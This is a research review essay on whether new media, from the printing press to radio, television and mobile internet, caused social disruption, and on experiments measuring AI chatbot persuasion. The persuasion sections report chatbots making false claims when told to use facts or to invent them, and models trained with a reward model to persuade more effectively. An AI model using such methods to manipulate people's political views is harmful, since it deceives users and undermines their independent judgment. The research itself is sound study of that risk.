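In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin studied the printing press's effect on the Reformation by comparing cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that had none. Printers favoured places with educated customers, who might have turned Protestant anyway, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. Printing spread outwards from Gutenberg's workshop there, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner whatever their citizens believed. He estimated that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

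That effect is enormous, and a change of religion that lasts for generations is a large disruption by any reasonable definition. The main doubt is whether distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Places near Mainz were also roughly those near the heart of the Holy Roman Empire, where a weak emperor left princes and city councils unusually free to choose a side. Statistical controls can remove some of that difference but probably not all of it.

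*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) compares the timing of witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of printed witch-hunting manuals. One of these, the *Malleus Maleficarum* from the 1480s, set out a theory of witchcraft and gave courts instructions for trying witches. Trials became more common after new editions appeared, and cities were also more likely to start holding trials when their neighbours had done so.

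This evidence is weaker than Rubin's because the timing and location of new editions were not random. Printers may have reissued the book because interest in witches was already rising. But the case illustrates how a medium can affect society with little new writing. One inquisitor's manual, reprinted for nearly two centuries, gave local courts a procedure to follow.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

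German radio provides a better test, because its political content changed direction abruptly. It was deliberately apolitical until 1929. The Weimar government then introduced news with a pro-government slant and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of radio and kept their opponents off the air.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these changes, together with differences in reception, to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote in five parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and checked it against radio subscriptions. Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the government controlled the content. The party won 18.2% in September 1930, compared with an estimated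 22.3% without radio. By March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting in which Hitler spoke 16 times, the effect had reversed. The party won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

The 2.9 points are an average over all voters, and only a third of households owned a radio even in 1934. If the broadcasts affected only people in those households, the effect on them would have been about 9 points. But many neighbours came round to listen, so the true figure would have been smaller.

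It is harder to say whether it changed history. The Nazis and their nationalist partner, which won 8% in the same election, together had a narrow majority. They would have lost it if those 2.9 points had gone to the opposition. But Hitler was already chancellor and had begun arresting Communist leaders, so he might well have stayed in power without a majority.

The main doubt about the estimate is that the Nazis were also attacking opponents' meetings and suppressing their newspapers during those five weeks. If they did this more effectively in places with good reception, the estimate wrongly attributes some of the result to radio. A permanent difference between town and country, by contrast, can't explain why the effect of radio changed sign, and Adena and colleagues found no effect on outcomes from before the political broadcasts began.

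Hitler's appearances in person seem to have mattered much less. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) compared how the vote changed in places with and without his speeches from 1927 to 1933, over five national elections. They found a negligible effect on the Nazi vote except in the 1932 presidential run-off, when, according to IFLScience, his speeches gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies. That campaign lasted only a month, and his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances.

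The two studies are compatible, and together they come close to testing whether a speaker's skill matters more than the reach of the medium. Hitler was a celebrated speaker, but his speeches in person had little measurable effect, and much of the audience had presumably come because it already agreed with him. His party had a noticeable effect through radio, which reached people at home. The test is imperfect because Hitler was also head of the government by the time he had the radio. In addition, newspapers could carry a speech to towns he never visited, so comparing visited and unvisited places misses any influence that spread nationally.

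### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular radio station with close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Popular accounts often treat the station as a main cause of the genocide.

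In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much violence the radio station RTLM caused during the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Rwanda is hilly, so one village could receive the station while a ridge blocked the signal to another. He used the terrain to predict reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same commune, the next administrative unit up. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by individuals.

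An increase of one standard deviation in a village's radio coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participation in the genocide. This suggests that the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no effect on violence, so access to radio alone was not enough to cause it.

Much of the influence reached beyond the listeners. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 6,000 additional militia members to radio reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring ones. A threshold model would predict this spillover if militias recruited more easily once others had joined. He found no such spillover for individual violence.

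The obvious weakness is that he measured where people could receive the station, and nobody knows who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, collected reasons to think that reception and listening were quite different. In the reception data, only about 20% of the population could receive the station, yet 34% of households owned a radio. Rural Africans often carried radios to the fields, which in Rwanda were mostly on slopes with better reception than the valleys. Rwandans without radios went to other people's houses to listen. One militia member listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard.

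Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to some of the villages, then used it to predict which of two other villages had seen more violence. The model was right 64.4% of the time with the radio variable and 64.5% without it. He also cites a study by Nyseth Brehm that compared whole communes and found no significant association between RTLM coverage and killing.

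These objections reduce confidence in the 10% figure but don't overturn it. Random errors about who listened would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. The errors would exaggerate the effect only if they were related to violence, which is possible, since terrain influenced both reception and where people settled. The prediction test is not very sensitive. Even the full model does only moderately better than chance, so the test could easily miss a cause of a tenth of the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's design also relies on differences between villages in the same commune, which averaging over the commune removes.

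In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus reports a survey of 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, held in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said it had not. Nobody named radio as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. Prisoners may lie, but those who wanted to shift the blame could have used the radio as an excuse.

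Straus also found that most of the killing took place in April and early May, before the most inflammatory known broadcasts, which date from mid-May onwards. But the surviving record is thin. Of the 34 broadcasts for which the tribunal produced transcripts, only four definitely come from the peak of the killing, and eleven have no date. Straus concludes that the station had marginal effects, such as coordinating local elites and emboldening people who already wanted violence. He held the same view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate.

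The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. If 15% of perpetrators say that radio led them to attack, it isn't surprising to estimate that it accounted for 10% of participation. A man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully say that radio hadn't led him to attack, even if the broadcasts had persuaded the neighbour. On Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, about 90% of participation would have happened without the station. The government, the army and the militias had organised a genocide in the middle of a civil war, and radio seems to have made it somewhat larger.

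### Television as news and as entertainment

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, shows how much a single slanted source can affect voting in a stable democracy when its audience has many others. It began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about 20% of towns carried it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that which towns got the channel early was largely accidental, after accounting for differences such as the size of the local cable system. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available.

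About 35% of households could receive Fox News in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it raised the Republican vote share nationally by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so Fox News could well have decided the election.

The towns that got Fox had shown no unusual swing to the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, which suggests that cable companies did not add it where voters were already moving to the right. The effect per viewer is much less certain. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

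*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) describes how Brazilian soap operas influenced family size without making an argument. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, with no government campaign for smaller families. During much of that time, the country's dominant network, Rede Globo, showed evening serials about families far smaller than those of most viewers. In the serials the study examined, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children, and 21% had only one.

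Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, and the study used census data to compare birth rates before and after it arrived. A woman in an area with the signal was about 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of about 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in those areas were also more likely to name their children after characters in the serials, which suggests they were responding to the stories and not just to owning a television.

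The main doubt is whether Globo's signal arrived first in areas that were modernising anyway. The study compares each area with itself over time, but that can't rule out every local change that coincided with the signal's arrival. The effect also explains only a small part of Brazil's fall in fertility, a 5% reduction compared with a total fall of more than 60%. Smaller families also aren't a harm. The case matters here because viewers tuned in for romance and intrigue, and had little reason to be on guard against a message about family size.

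Those serials are not evidence about mediocre stories, because professional writers produced them. But they suggest that influencing behaviour does not require skill at argument. A chatbot that talks to people every day about recipes and relationships could conceivably have a similar influence if it kept presenting one way of living as normal.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya matched the growth of 3G mobile networks with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, by about 6 percentage points in a region that went from no coverage to full coverage. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the government censored the traditional press.

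The networks may have expanded fastest in places where opinion was changing for other reasons. As a check, the study also used regional differences in lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction, and found a similar result. Because the study measured access to the mobile internet as a whole, it is less clear which part was responsible. The feed-ranking algorithms of social networks may have contributed.

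A fall in trust is also not always harmful, because people may be learning something true. Reports of real corruption, such as the leaked Panama Papers, raised people's estimates of corruption more in regions with 3G. But as confidence fell in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. The spread of 3G is probably the closest historical case to the claim about AI, because the change went in the same direction in many countries even though no single author or government was behind the content.

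### What carries over to AI

Print, radio and television are famous because they mattered, and researchers have rarely studied less important media such as teletext. Results vary even for the media they have studied. Danning lists a study that found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany, and another that found less collective violence in African countries with more radios. Researchers have linked mobile phone coverage to more violence in Africa but to less in Iraq and Myanmar. History therefore shows that a medium without intelligence can contribute to a large disruption, but we can't use it to estimate the probability that the next medium will. This mixed record gives people less reason to worry about AI than a list of famous cases would.

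The medium was also rarely the main cause. Apart from Rubin's result for the Reformation, the measured effects are small compared with those of other causes. Mass unemployment helped the Nazis more than radio did, and in Rwanda face-to-face recruitment seems to have drawn more people into the violence than RTLM did. Even a small contribution to a catastrophe can be terrible, as the estimate of 51,000 perpetrators shows. But the realistic comparison for AI of ordinary ability is with something that makes an existing crisis worse.

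Influence was often stronger where people heard only one side. The Nazis controlled the radio in March 1933, Hitler's speeches had some effect when his opponent stayed at home, and mobile internet reduced support for governments more where they had censored the press. Fox News competed with other channels and shifted the national vote by at most 0.2 percentage points. Competition between AI products could limit their influence in the same way only if their slants differed, but the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way.

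The most important difference from AI is that these media needed people to write or speak their content. Someone had to write the *Malleus* before a press could copy it, and RTLM needed presenters, whereas a language model can produce the text itself. This makes AI more worrying where a shortage of writers used to limit campaigns. But some past authors were very skilled, and history doesn't show that machine text of average quality would have had the same effect. Farrell and colleagues add that large models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. If so, a model may be unlikely to come up with a new heresy by itself, and more likely to make everyone's views slightly more alike, which is a slower kind of disruption. A person with a radical idea can still use a model to repeat it.

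Effects also depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased denunciations and deportations of Jews most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they measured partly by pogroms in 1348–1350. In places with historically little anti-Semitism, it had the opposite effect. Broadcasting sends everybody the same message, so backlash among some listeners limits its influence. A chatbot can say different things to different people, and even a crude guess at who is sympathetic would avoid some of the backlash.

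AI is more worrying than any earlier medium because of its speed. Print took decades to change anything, and earlier media were slow to build an audience. German radio needed about ten years to reach a third of households, but once it had an audience, a change of content had an effect within five weeks. Chatbots can gain an audience much faster because they run on phones and computers that people already own, and a company can change the instructions of a popular chatbot in an afternoon.

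Societies eventually adapted to new media. Farrell and colleagues cite editors, peer review and libel law for print, and point out that such institutions arose only because people worked for them over long periods, that they worked unevenly, and that they needed constant revision. Earlier successes are a reason to expect that defences against AI are possible, but AI can spread much faster than print did, so those defences may not be ready in time.

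Controls meant to protect the public can also pass to a government that misuses them. The Weimar government's control of radio worked as intended in 1930, when it reduced the Nazi vote share by about 4 percentage points. In the second half of 1932, the government centralised the broadcasting companies and placed them under the Ministry of the Interior. A few months later, Hitler became chancellor and took over the system. A regulator with the power to filter what AI systems tell the public could reduce errors, as it does in Bos and Bosi's model, but the next government would inherit that power.

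## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments can test whether an AI's own words persuade people, which the history of earlier media can't show. They can also compare weak models with strong ones, the comparison that matters most for the claim that AI of ordinary ability can cause large disruption.

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people recruited online to rate their agreement with a statement, usually about a policy, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which reads a persuasive message or chats with an AI, or a control group, which reads nothing or chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average final ratings is a fair estimate of the persuasion effect. Some researchers skip the first rating, but they then need more participants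 to reach the same precision.

An effect of 6 points means the average rating rose by 6. It doesn't mean that 6% of people changed sides, because many people may each have moved a little. Other researchers report the share of people who agree with the statement, and those figures can't be compared directly with average ratings.

A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn that such impressions rarely match a message's real effect. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on impressions when it rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion.

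### GPT-3 and real propaganda

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested propaganda written by GPT-3, the model Kokotajlo had been discussing (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style, and had it write three new articles.

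In an experiment with 8,221 American adults, 24.4% of people who had read no article on a topic agreed with the propagandist's main point. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda. GPT-3 was therefore slightly less persuasive than propaganda that contained grammatical errors and that only 38.7% of readers found trustworthy. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Without them, agreement was 45.6%, which was not clearly lower than for the original propaganda.

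With a little human help to improve the prompts and select the best of the three articles on each subject, agreement rose further, to 52.7%. That figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because Goldstein and colleagues identified the best articles from the readers' own responses, and some probably scored highest by chance. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a survey to find out.

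The topics also made persuasion easy. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers probably had a settled opinion about that, and the article was probably most of what they knew about it. Changing someone's mind about taxes or abortion is harder. Participants also answered right after reading, so their answers don't show how long the effect lasted.

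Other early systems were also about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions. The meta-analysis mostly covers systems older than ChatGPT, so it can't show how AI compares with people in 2026.

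### Larger models and single messages

GPT-3's failures suggest that a model needs to stay on the subject to be persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment on how much ability beyond that matters. The experiment used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were then among the best available. Each model wrote messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. Each of the 25,982 participants, all American adults, read one message by a model, one by a human researcher, or no message.

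A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive. If the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, but a curve that flattens out sooner fitted the data better. On that curve, a model a hundred times larger than the assumed size of the best ones would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than they are. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best models and the human researchers. No model was significantly more persuasive than the researchers.

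To explain why some models persuaded more than others, Hackenburg and colleagues scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. Between 2.5 and 3 the effect rose steeply, and the best models already scored 3. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict persuasiveness. This analysis was exploratory, and models that stay on the issue may also be better in other ways. But it suggests that a model needs some minimum competence to write a persuasive short political message and that further ability adds little, which supports the claim that AI of ordinary ability can cause large disruption.

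*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that ChatGPT was more persuasive than GPT-3 in one political task. In another experiment it covers, a model with 7 billion parameters was worse than larger ones at adjusting its persuasiveness on request.

### Conversations and the number of claims

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by chatbots. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. About two fifths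 of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive in this study too, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add about 3.2 points.

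Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o.

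They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is partly right, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's service. The result shows that a small model can persuade well when a stronger model chooses its replies. Someone with only a laptop might not get 9 points. The 6 points are the better measure of what the small model could do unaided.

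The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

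Across all the conversations, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

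Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered much less. Kokotajlo expected tools to be especially powerful if they learned what works on each type of person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored using data about each reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In the British conversations, personal information added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The reward model is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind, because it learned from what had worked on thousands of earlier listeners. It helped the free models more than personal information did.

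Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring, and none from interaction, whereas the British experiments found an advantage for conversation. The British result probably deserves more weight, because a gain of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller sample like theirs.

### Voters before real elections

Support for a presidential candidate is usually more stable than opinion on a single policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports an experiment on candidate support. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale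 of 0 to 100 and say about a third of it remained a month later.

The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points, though The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, gives the second figure as 1.51. The health site also reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. According to Science in Poland, the Canadian effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not refer to facts, which agrees with the British results.

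The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether the chatbots were more or less persuasive than people. The same method moved Canadians nearly three times as far as Americans, which suggests that the audience can matter as much as the quality of the chatbot. One plausible reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard a great deal about both Harris and Trump.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

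By 2026 AI had become more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paired 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders, without telling them which they had. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The human persuaders were unusually strong. Besides ordinary online workers, they included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment the AI faced 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

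The ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. In the experiments with workers and debaters, the AI moved opinion by about 13.9 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. After coaching, 43 returning debaters moved opinion by only 9.7 points, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

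The AI also raised more money. The researchers gave participants £1 and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating meant giving up money, unlike agreeing with a survey statement, so the donations are better evidence that the AI had a real effect. The stakes were still low, because participants could give away only the £1 they had just received.

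The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from its speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its advantage disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

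The slowdown is good evidence that the volume of text matters. It doesn't show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the slower version also wrote less and kept people waiting. Part of the human disadvantage was also artificial, because the chat system blocked pasting and didn't let people start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs could have answered faster.

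These results complicate the claim that AI of ordinary ability can cause large disruption. The AI was more persuasive than the experts within a single conversation, which seems superhuman if speed counts as part of capability. If speed counts as scale instead, the AI's messages were only as good as those of coached elite debaters, which is still much better than ordinary. Even the slowed AI was about twice as persuasive as the average online worker, so the study doesn't show that a fast but mediocre writer would beat a champion.

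Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. These results make it more plausible that a weaker model could persuade well even when it gets many claims wrong, if a long stream of believable claims is what persuades people and the model can produce one. Nobody has yet tested a small, fast model against the debaters.

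Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When people received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on their donations. A shift of 1.9 points months after a 14-minute conversation is remarkable, but it is unknown whether further conversations would add to it.

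### How much ability adds

The British experiments make it possible to compare weak models, strong models and people. In the table, effects labelled 2025 come from the study with 76,977 participants, and those labelled 2026 come from the contests with human experts.

| Persuader | Study | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 2026 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training in persuasion | 2025 | about 6 |
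| Professional canvassers | 2026 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 2026 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2025 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model | 2025 | about 9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 2026 | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed | 2026 | about 9.7 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 2025 | 11.8 |
| AI at full speed | 2026 | 13.9 |
| Estimated best combination of model, training and prompt | 2025 | 15.9 |

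The two studies used different issues and instructions, so small differences between their results mean little. For example, the 2026 models always used the fact-heavy prompt, while the 2025 figures for named models average over several prompts. This difference in prompts alone could explain the rise from 11.8 to 13.9, so the comparison gives no clear evidence that newer models are more persuasive than GPT-4o was in March 2025.

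As models become more capable, their persuasiveness rises steeply at first and then more gradually. A model that can't stay on the subject persuades nobody. A small free model that can is at least roughly as persuasive as an ordinary person, and has about half the effect of the March 2025 GPT-4o. Later improvements, including larger models, better training and better prompts, have together raised the effect to about two or two and a half times that of the small model. For single messages, persuasiveness rises even less with capability.

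By the reach-times-effect formula, an operator with the small model could match one with the best model by reaching two or three times as many people. Since a message can reach ten people or ten million, reach will often matter more than persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Training the small model took about a fiftieth of the computing power estimated for GPT-4o, which puts it well below the EU's threshold for safety and security duties.

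### Whether anyone would listen

The strongest reason to doubt that these effects would carry over to real life is that the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to compete for attention with everything else on a person's phone. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most AI experiments test only whether people accept a message, because everyone in the treatment group receives it.

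Real campaigns have struggled to change votes. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, citing *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments. If AI only produced more leaflets and advertisements, there would be little reason to expect it to do better.

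It is less clear that conversations would fail in the same way. In the study with 76,977 people, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. Participants in the American election experiment also stayed, even though, as Nature Asia notes, they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the participants in both studies had already decided to spend time on a paid survey, unlike someone scrolling through a social media feed.

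Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the 2018 review, also co-wrote the study that addressed this problem most carefully. In its first experiment, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants by 0.36 and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or slightly more so.

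These models were therefore about as persuasive as good human campaign material. The result is consistent with the AI's later victory over the debaters. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and the chatbot wrote at most 281 words in the median conversation. The models that beat the debaters typically wrote more than that in a single reply.

### The price of a persuaded voter

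To include the cost of getting noticed, Chen and colleagues estimated how much a campaign would pay for each person it persuades:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / persuasion effect

The researchers measured the cost of a chatbot conversation in three ways. The first was to advertise through Meta, Facebook's parent company, where $200 of advertisements inviting people to chat produced 55 conversations. The second was to run advertisements that offered $1 for taking part, and the third was to recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For human persuasion, they used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They assumed that every chatbot conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their first experiment, and that an advertisement has a hundredth of that effect, because viewers may hardly watch it.

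| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot is cheaper on these figures, but the comparison depends heavily on how far the advertisement's experimental effect is discounted. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of that effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. If 14% remains, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs roughly seven to ten times as much.

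The 1% is defensible because field experiments have found such small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Applying no discount to the chatbot's effect is harder to defend. People who type replies are paying attention, so the discount should be smaller than for an advertisement, but Chen and colleagues saw in the transcripts that Prolific participants engaged more willingly than people recruited through Meta. Even against the $100 advertisement, the chatbot stays cheaper only if real conversations produce at least about half to three quarters of the experimental effect, depending on how the campaign finds its users. All these "voters" are people who changed their minds about one policy, not necessarily about how to vote.

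The number of people who will talk to the chatbot limits its influence more than price does. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 of them if it talked to them all. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people, for roughly $4.2 million in advertising and gift cards. Those 57,000 people could decide a close election if enough of them lived in the right states and voted accordingly, but they would be less than 0.05% of those who saw the invitation. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods.

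Their calculation assumes that a campaign has to pay to reach people, but a company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience. Chen and colleagues quote an estimate that six leading chatbots together had about 121 million daily users in March 2025. If the company paid only to run the model, at about 5 cents per conversation, the same 5-point effect would cost $1 per person persuaded. However, most users come for help with homework or recipes, and many would probably leave if the chatbot insisted on discussing immigration. Slightly slanting the answers to questions users already ask would be easier to sustain, even if it changed each user's views less.

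## Field studies of social media feeds and chatbots in everyday use

Much of the political influence of social networks and popular chatbots is probably a side effect of companies designing feeds to keep people scrolling and chatbots to be helpful and pleasant. Researchers have studied feeds in real use for longer than chatbots, and the feed experiments are much closer to ordinary life than a ten-minute persuasion trial.

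### How a ranker orders posts

A feed ranker is the program that decides which posts a user sees first. Companies differ in the details, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The ranker collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts similar users have liked.
2. For each post, it estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or stop to watch it. The estimates come from what this user and similar users did with earlier posts.
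3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It puts the posts in order of score, usually with a few extra rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account.

With only two kinds of response, the score would be

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a user has a 6% chance of liking a post about a new bus route and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post that insults the user's political party, both chances are 3%. If likes and replies count equally, the bus post scores 0.07 and the insulting post 0.06. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the bus post scores 0.11 and the insulting post 0.18, so the insulting post ranks first. The person who chose that weight may only have wanted livelier conversations.

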